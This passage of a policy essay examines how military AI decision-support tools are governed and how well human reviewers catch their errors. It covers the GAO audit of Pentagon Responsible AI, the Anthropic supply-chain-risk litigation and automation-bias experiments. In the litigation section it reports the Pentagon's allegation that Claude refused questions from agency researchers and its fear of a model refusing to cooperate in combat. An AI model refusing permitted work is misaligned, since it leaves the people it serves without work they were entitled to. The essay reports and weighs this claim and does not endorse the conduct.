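Britain has a stronger internal rule. Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024, gives mandatory direction on "dependable" AI across defence, including AI outside weapons. It requires the main parts of the ministry to name senior officers responsible for AI, and covers risk assessment and testing throughout a system's life. It therefore covers a British planning assistant, whereas Directive 3000.09 probably would not cover an American one.

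NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including "explainability and traceability". The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and a summit in Seoul produced the Blueprint for Action in 2024. Both texts are backed by more countries than belong to NATO, but neither is legally binding. The Blueprint is unusual in mentioning decision-support systems by name, and it states that personnel should be able to understand and trace the systems' outputs.

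| Instrument | Legal force | Human review | Traceability | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binding on treaty parties; verification also binds as custom | Verify the target | None | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon, for weapon systems | Appropriate human judgement over force | Auditable technology and data | Before fielding and after significant changes |
| US principles and tenets | Adopted by memorandum | Appropriate judgement and care | Auditable methods and data | Throughout the system's life |
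| JSP 936 | Mandatory inside the UK Ministry of Defence | Human responsibility, with named senior officers | Documented risks and decisions | Throughout the system's life |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Human responsibility | Explainability and traceability | Validation by NATO or its members |
| Political Declaration | Political commitment | Trained users who know about automation bias | Auditable methods and documentation | Throughout the system's life, with monitoring of self-updating systems |

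The instrument with the greatest legal force is the least specific about AI. The Political Declaration lists nearly all the safeguards, but no court can enforce it. Support for such texts has also weakened. The United States and China declined to endorse the declaration issued at the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not fill the gap.

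### What GAO found inside the Pentagon

GAO's audit shows how the people who build and buy systems apply a set of principles in practice. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Each answered questions about one AI project, or "use case". The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal.

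| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Had the organisation set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |
| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | Seven had |
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six had; four had not |
| Did any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |

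The answer about requirements may be the most serious. A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, and testers check the product against it. If no requirement for the brigade's platform mentions the age of sources, the platform can present an eleven-day-old patrol report as current and still pass every test. Adding the requirement after the contractor has finished takes longer and costs more.

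"Don't know" is a milder answer than "no", and Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. But a team that plans to monitor outputs must arrange the data, staff and money before deployment. The four offices that had identified no operational risks may have safer systems than the six that had, or they may have searched less thoroughly.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two individual comments that are directly relevant to LLMs. A Marine Corps response described the department's Responsible AI tools as unavailable in the classified environment, where much intelligence work takes place. An Air Force response complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An office using such a model can still test it from the outside, but will struggle to explain why its results change.

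GAO warned against generalising from its ten selected projects, which were not a representative sample. The department had reported 378 use cases by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of between about 7 and 65 per cent. The survey, done months before the January strategy and the war with Iran, recorded what officials reported about their own projects and did not measure how often any system was wrong.

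GAO's findings about the department's central management of Responsible AI do not depend on that sample. As of April 2026, four years after the Pathway was published, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished. The division in charge of Responsible AI was authorised to have ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three as of February. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation that had moved the AI office from the deputy secretary's authority to the research chief's. The department also cut the staff of its independent testing office in 2025.

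The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are meant to share problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that collaboration would have eased difficulties they had during those months. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to find out what others were doing while it built its own governance structure. The council has since met again, but it has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they meet. In its 2022 Pathway, the DoD had told the council to obtain one.

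GAO recommended that the AI office issue the charter and deal with its staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither as of 22 October, though that was only eight days after GAO published the recommendations. An older case gives more reason to doubt that the Pentagon will follow through. GAO had recommended a timeline for defining the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and submitted a plan in August 2024, but it had sent GAO nothing further by September 2025, and the recommendation was still open in May 2026.

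### Can a supplier's contract do the job?

If public rules are vague and unevenly applied, the company that makes the model might impose its own limits, as Anthropic tried to do. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon then sought to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the talks broke down. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed the department to bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

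The Pentagon argues that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker may object halfway through an operation. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that the company had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate in combat. In a television interview on 20 November, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, described the limits more broadly than Anthropic did. He said the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant Anthropic's general terms of service, while Anthropic was describing the two exceptions it wanted in the negotiations.

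Anthropic has argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the government punished it for saying so. Seventeen former national security officials supported it in a brief of 20 October. They noted that Hegseth had announced the supply-chain risk designation four days before he issued the formal determination, and called the later reasoning a pretext. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

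The courts have split, partly because the department used two statutes. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that it violated its statute and was retaliation for protected speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The second statute covers the risk that someone "may sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that such a risk did not require bad intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

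On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by the start of December, and the designation remains in effect in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

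The contract has proved to be a weak safeguard. A supplier can enforce its terms by training the model to refuse certain tasks or by withholding updates, but under the September ruling that influence can justify excluding the supplier. The Pentagon could also turn to other companies, so Anthropic's refusal had more effect on which model staffs used than on what they could do with it. Winning on rehearing would remove the designation, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

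One can also reasonably object to letting companies set such limits at all. Voters can't remove a supplier's executives, and a command that uses three models might have to follow three sets of rules. But the former officials' concern about incentives is still serious, because developers who expect to be punished for proposing a restriction have less reason to do so, even when the model is plainly unfit for the task.

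The two exceptions would have done little for the brigade anyway, because neither covers a summary that omits a clinic or a chatbot that misidentifies a ship's cargo, as long as a person approves the resulting action. As the buyer, the Pentagon could address those errors through contract terms that require suppliers to give notice before they change a model, share test results and keep logs that investigators can read. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose similar acquisition standards for reliability and for how easily the department can monitor a system. Such terms would have met the Air Force's complaint about opaque models without restricting any lawful operation.

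## How often do human reviewers catch a machine's errors?

In practice, the last check on a machine's output is usually a person reading it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly by testing students, pilots and doctors.

Automation bias includes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, such as the bridge plan's load limit of 60 tonnes, and errors of omission, where they miss something the machine did not flag, such as the clinic. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An officer who distrusts the software might dismiss its correct warning that a ford has flooded.

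*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of a machine's wrong decisions that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of its right decisions that the person rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything has zero overreliance but 100 per cent underreliance, so one figure means little without the other. Neither figure covers the clinic, because the draft contained no advice about it to accept or reject.

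### A monitor that failed twelve times in a hundred

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target in a simple flight simulator. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of the students had the aid, a monitor that announced these events and told them what to do.

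Across 100 events, the monitor failed to alert the students six times and gave them a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by glancing at the screen.

| Average per student | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the monitor did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
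| Followed, of the 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses in all 100 cases | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the monitor scored five points higher overall than students without it, but did far worse when it failed. They missed about 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

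The value of such an aid depends on how often it fails. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the monitor would have stopped raising the total once it failed in about one case in five. But that calculation counts every event equally, and in war one missed event can matter more than eleven that went well.

The students expected the monitor to miss some events, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of them when the true figure was 94. Even so, students who felt more strongly that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

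Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that, when the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer who honestly recalls checking a figure may also be wrong.

The simulator results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Officers might do worse than the students, because checking a gauge takes a second and checking a summary takes far longer. But they might also do better, because they usually have more than a few seconds to check and a stronger motive than course credit.

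### Friend or foe

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a more military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to examine a partly obscured picture of each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

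Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time when they received advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Their data only partly support this conclusion, because a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, the average participant got 2.65 out of five right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, especially from an aid said to have undergone "extensive testing and training".

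Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted right and wrong decisions in rounds where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer and the picture was clear enough to show which answer was right. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. After adjusting for age, skill and other differences, they estimate that cadets followed 8.3 per cent of the wrong advice and the survey group 18.2 per cent. They conclude that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

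Cadets rejected right advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 per cent of rounds compared with 45.1 per cent. Both figures understate the problem because they are shares of all rounds, including those where the AI was wrong. Cadets followed 8.3 per cent of the wrong advice, and this happened in 3.9 per cent of rounds, which suggests that the advice was wrong in about 47 per cent of rounds and right in about 53 per cent. On that basis, cadets rejected roughly five-sixths of the right advice, though this is only a rough estimate because the adjusted figure comes from a slightly different set of rounds.

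The cadets mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. They had some reason to, since they got 77 per cent right in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. But their low rate of following wrong advice may reflect stubbornness as much as good judgement. A staff with the same habit would adopt few of a model's errors but also miss most of its useful corrections.

One feature of the experiment probably makes the results overstate how well reviewers catch errors in LLM output. Each cadet had already formed an opinion when the advice arrived, while an officer who opens a finished draft often has no answer of his own. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because the participants always identified the aircraft themselves before seeing the AI's advice.

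### Patriot and Vincennes

Crews have made similar mistakes with real aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the Patriot system had classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an error in an automated aid set off a complicated series of human and machine failures, and the units' practice of defaulting to automated settings contributed to them. The operators' trust in the machine was therefore partly army policy, and to exercise better judgement they would have had to go against their units' usual practice.

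Fifteen years earlier, the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as the opposite failure, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. That account is slightly oversimplified. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a descending fighter. They may have misread the display, or seen what they expected to see, without deciding to distrust the system.

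Neither the ship nor the battery used a language model. Their computers tracked and classified radar contacts, and the crews had minutes at most to act. Officers reviewing a draft plan usually have longer, but they also have much more to check. The two disasters show that trained crews can make either mistake when lives are at stake. They don't show how often review works, because a crew that correctly overrules its computer rarely makes the news.

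### When the adviser is a language model

The closest evidence on LLMs comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

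Physicians given unaltered advice chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given flawed advice. Scores for the quality of their reasoning fell from 84.9 to 73.3 per cent. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, it got about 62 per cent of the altered ones right. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the wrong advice may have done even worse.

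The physicians resembled staff officers more closely than the students did. They were professionals trained for the purpose, they had more than twelve minutes per case, and they were free to ignore the fluent text they read. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether they would have done better without it. The advice also contained errors in half the cases, far more than a command would tolerate. Errors that frequent might put a reader on guard, in which case rarer ones would be harder to catch. A follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that cues about the advice's likely accuracy raised reasoning scores by 7.6 points, so the losses can be reduced.

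The way an LLM writes may be part of the problem. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered a question, read an LLM's analysis and could then revise their answer. Some corrected a mistake, but all except one of the models also led a non-trivial number of people to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Participants explained their revisions in writing, and 58.9 per cent of the cases the researchers coded fitted authority bias, or deference to a source that seems authoritative. The official format of the false report about the Chinese ship may have had the same effect on its readers.

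No published controlled experiment appears to have measured how often commanders or their staffs catch errors in LLM-drafted plans. Kahn and colleagues describe their work, which involved cadets but no LLM, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The physicians' 62 per cent and the cadets' 8 per cent therefore cannot be applied to a brigade.

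### Better together than apart?

Even a reviewer who catches many errors may also spoil good output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore collected experiments that had tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They found 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and drew 370 comparisons from them. To put different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*:

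*g* ≈ (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. The full formula also corrects for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

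The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 and the combination 69. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

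The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations showed losses on decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to show gains on creative tasks such as writing or making images (*g* = 0.19), though those gains could be due to chance. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person made the final choice. Commanders approve targets proposed by software in the same way. Drafting courses of action is closer to the creative tasks, so an LLM might help a staff write plans but do little to help the commander choose among them.

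Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of LLMs. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. Humans and AI together did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 comparisons included the AI's own score. The exact values are less certain than the pattern because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each step.

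Comparing a human-machine team with whichever of the two does better alone is a demanding test. Experimenters learn which was better only after scoring the answers, and when the scores are close, luck helps decide which is higher. A commander doesn't know this in advance. He also can't lawfully hand an attack over to the model just because its average score is higher, so for targeting, the comparison with people alone is often more relevant. Average scores also treat all errors alike. A reviewer who delays ten sound strikes and stops one on a clinic makes the decisions less accurate than the software's alone, but most people would still want him there.

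### Errors left after review

A simple calculation shows what a catch rate means in practice. Suppose a headquarters' software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors stops 30 and lets 20 through. If a second reviewer catches 60 per cent of those 20, only 8 remain. In general:

errors left = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂)

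Here *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the error rate and *c*₁ is the first reviewer's catch rate. *c*₂ is the second reviewer's catch rate among the errors the first missed, which may be much lower than the second reviewer's overall catch rate. Two officers who read the same three-page draft without the engineers' report are likely to miss the same wrong load limit. If the second reviewer misses every error the first missed, *c*₂ is zero and 20 errors still get through.

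Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, on a version of the flight task in which the monitor again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, they missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference. The partners were also solving arithmetic problems, so they were not giving the monitor their full attention, but many officers who must sign a plan also have their attention divided.

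Review also does harm when reviewers reject good advice. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the 950 sound recommendations, and a rejection by either reviewer is enough to block one.

| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations let through | Good recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 20 | 95 |
| Two independent reviewers | 8 | About 180 |
| Two reviewers who always agree | 20 | 95 |

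One reviewer stops 30 errors but also rejects 95 good recommendations. That is worthwhile if letting an error through does more than about three times as much harm as losing a good recommendation. A second independent reviewer stops 12 more errors and rejects about 85 more good recommendations, so adding one is worthwhile only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm. A second reviewer is easily justified when an error could lead to a strike on a clinic, but not when it would only make a fuel estimate slightly wasteful. Rejecting a good recommendation can also be deadly, for example if an officer dismisses a correct warning of an ambush.

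The catch rate may also fall as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new model cuts the number of wrong recommendations from 50 to 25, but the reviewer, after weeks of finding little to correct, catches only 20 per cent of them. Then 20 errors get through, the same number as before.

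None of these figures includes omissions, since an option that the software never proposed is not among the 1,000 recommendations.

### Can a weak check do harm?

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argues that such requirements can make matters worse. The evidence he reviewed suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Because the policies are written as though people can, they lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial software and give agencies what Green calls "a false sense of security". When the software does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be checking it.

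The argument applies fairly well to military decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read Directive 3000.09 as excluding decision-support software on a similar assumption, so the presence of a reviewer becomes a reason to test the software less.

With the same software, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors reduces 50 errors per 1,000 outputs to 20. Green is concerned, though, that the promise of review changes which software an agency accepts. If a command would reject a system with a 15 per cent error rate but buys it because "a person will check", the software makes 150 errors and the reviewer misses 60. The better system would have made 50 with no reviewer.

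The evidence supports Green's claim that people are unable to do the job when checking is slow or the reviewer knows less than the machine, but it is much weaker when the reviewer has the facts at hand. Kahn and colleagues regard automation bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training. Their cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, though the cadets were matching the shape of a wing against a guide. The two meta-analyses found that people usually do better with AI than without it. But people can do better on average and still miss most of the machine's errors, as Skitka's students did.

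A third objection is that the law, in Article 57, places the duty to verify on people, however good they are at it. That is a sound reason to keep a named officer in the process, but it doesn't make the officer's review effective. If the officer has no realistic way to find the error, naming one mainly determines who is blamed.

Green would keep human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval before adopting it. Public approval would be hard to arrange for a classified targeting system, although a legislative committee could examine one in closed session. The evidence would be much easier to produce. A command could plant known errors in the drafts for an exercise, as the researchers did with the physicians' cases, and count how many its officers found.

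## What does a reviewer need for the check to be more than a formality?

A command could plant errors in an exercise to measure how many its officers catch, but this would not show why they miss the rest. Military Times reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. One witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does little if reviewers lack the time, the information or the ability to challenge what they approve. The witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* includes campaigners and researchers but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. Their testimony is informed opinion, and Mysyshyn's conditions still have to be checked against evidence. To be able to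 challenge an output, a reviewer also has to be competent enough to see a fault, have the authority to refuse, and not suffer for causing a delay.

### How many minutes for each target?

People seem to reject a machine's wrong predictions more often when they have longer to think. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) gave participants between 10 and 25 seconds to predict whether students would pass a course after seeing an AI's prediction. The longer participants had, the more likely they were to depart from a wrong prediction. Reviewing a targeting file requires far more than 25 seconds, but the experiment at least supports the idea that more time helps.

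In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the imagery agency NGA, said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If those 20 people spent an hour only reviewing 1,000 recommendations, they would have 1.2 person-minutes for each. This is only an illustration, because it combines a claim about the software's output with a headcount from exercises some years earlier. Probasco writes that army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour.

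Suppose instead that every target gets a 30-minute check, long enough to open the main sources and look at a recent image. The total review time would then depend on the number of targets. Pigman reports a CSIS estimate that American strikes on Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Manson's figure that Maven can process 5,000 targets a day with LLMs.

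| Reported figure | Person-hours a day for 30-minute checks | Posts filled round the clock | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 500 targets struck a day | 150 to 250 | 6 to 10 | 19 to 31 |
| 1,000 targets struck in a day | 500 | 21 | 63 |
| 5,000 targets processed a day | 2,500 | 104 | 313 |
| 1,000 recommendations an hour, all day | 12,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

No command needs as many reviewers as the last row shows, because none strikes 1,000 targets an hour and only the targets it means to attack need a thorough check. On the busiest day of the Iran war, those checks would have taken 63 people, about 3 per cent of the posts that Maven saved in the exercises. The reviewers would have to be trained analysts, who are harder to find, and the half hour allowed for each target is an assumption. A well-known air base may need less, while an apartment block may need days of observation.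 Still, a military that could once staff a cell of 2,000 can find enough reviewers if it chooses to.

The pace is also partly a choice. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified at the hearing, told O'Connor that commands use these systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official described how a force works through its prepared target list about two weeks into a conflict and starts demanding new targets.

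Some targets can't wait, such as a mobile missile launcher that may fire or drive away within half an hour. Delaying that strike can kill the people the launcher fires on. But a factory stays where it is, so analysts can check its file before the war and look again before the strike. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that, according to US Central Command, AI has cut some processes from days and hours to seconds. When the target is a building, the command could use part of the saved time to check it.

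### Something to check against

More review time helps only if the reviewer can look at something besides the machine's output. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, came round to it, and eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. The software showed him little about why it had flagged them.

GZERO Media's account is about one man, and it doesn't establish whether anything he accepted was wrong. If the software was right nearly every time, accepting nearly everything was the correct response. Accepting a detection may also have been an early step, with other people checking the target later. It is more worrying that he couldn't see the reasons for the software's suggestions. He had no way to tell a good run of suggestions from a bad one, so his clicks added no information for anyone who relied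 on them.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) measured how much 24 participants checked a fault-diagnosis aid while running a simulated process plant. They could open other readings to verify the aid's advice, but most verified too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check the least. The result is tentative because the study had so few participants.

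A reviewer needs the competence to interpret the evidence. In the exercises that Probasco studied, soldiers noticed that Maven's image-recognition algorithms performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve them. The soldiers knew what the algorithms should have found and could see what was in the image. They also had engineers on hand, which is probably unusual. The former official who spoke to Defense One guessed that AI companies have one or two people on site to help military users, if any. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. For text, that requires knowledge of the subject more than of the software. For example, a logistics officer can see that 60 tonnes is high for an old road bridge, which a course on language models would not teach her.

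### Saying no

The evidence on authority to refuse comes mainly from outside the military. In a study by Pronovost and colleagues (2006), more than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan adopted a short list of hygiene steps for inserting catheters. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The units made several changes at once and had no control group, so the nurses' power to interrupt may account for only part of the fall.

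The nurses also had a written list to point to. Without a rule to cite, a captain who finds a draft plan "a bit thin" has to win an argument with a colonel. A command could decide, for example, that no target goes forward without an image from the last 48 hours, and that only a named senior officer may make an exception, in writing. The rule would sometimes delay a sound strike, but it would also make refusal routine, so that it depended less on a reviewer's courage.

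Protecting reviewers from being penalized for delay is harder, because commands have good reasons to measure speed. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What a command measures therefore probably affects how its officers review. Probasco reports that General Kurilla judged the progress of Maven's developers by the efficiency of targeting. This was a sensible way to keep engineers focused on results, but if a command judged reviewers by the same measure, every question they asked would count against them.

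Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, consider incentives of this kind a bigger problem than the technology. They argue that the volume of targets, the speed of the process and political pressure can reduce review to a formality even when a person can veto every target. Their evidence is mostly investigative reporting and legal commentary on current wars, so it can't establish how much each factor contributes. If they are right, a better model would not help a reviewer whose commander is pressing them to keep up the number of approved targets.

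### When the machine has already chosen

A reviewer could have time, sources, skill and authority and still see only what the software shows them. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, raises this objection to LLM agents, which choose their own next steps. Such an agent could decide which sensors to use, which reports to rely on and how to break a commander's intent into smaller tasks. Davidovic argues that by the time a person sees the recommended target, the agent has already made the decisions that matter most.

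Davidovic compares the AI agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, yet the officer has determined the outcome. Davidovic doesn't think live supervision solves the problem, since nobody can follow thousands of data streams at once and the supervisor would need a second AI to summarise the work of the first. She also doesn't accept that engineers exercised the necessary judgement when they designed and tested the agent, because it adapts to each situation in ways they could not foresee.

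Manson's reporting gives the argument some support. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military's decision cycle had people at six points. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points and leaving them to supervise at one. She based this on reporting from 2023 and 2024. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

The prosecutor comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show that final approval is worthless. Prosecutors have always depended on the police, and courts deal with this by giving the defence its own lawyer and access to the evidence. Commanders have also always depended on staff who choose what to show them. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer what she left out, and two officers will usually leave out different things, whereas one model may omit the same kind of report at every headquarters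 that uses it. This is a strong reason to have someone work from the original reports, at least for a sample of decisions. The objection applies more to an agent that gathers its own evidence than to an LLM that summarises forty documents a planner has chosen.

Davidovic thinks the logical conclusion is to ban such agents from data fusion and battle management, but she considers a ban unrealistic. She wants governments to stop counting a nominal human presence as a safety measure and to state exactly what humans still decide. For the brigade, that might mean recording that the commander approved the choice between two routes, but that nobody approved the list of reports the routes were based on.

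Supporters of these systems think they will leave more room for judgement. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET examined two slow staff processes, the resupply of ammunition and the planning of daily air sorties, which takes 72 hours. They concluded that decision-support software could make both faster with fewer people while maintaining quality and human judgement, though it would bring new risks. Probasco points out that the old manual process gave people many chances to make mistakes at each step.

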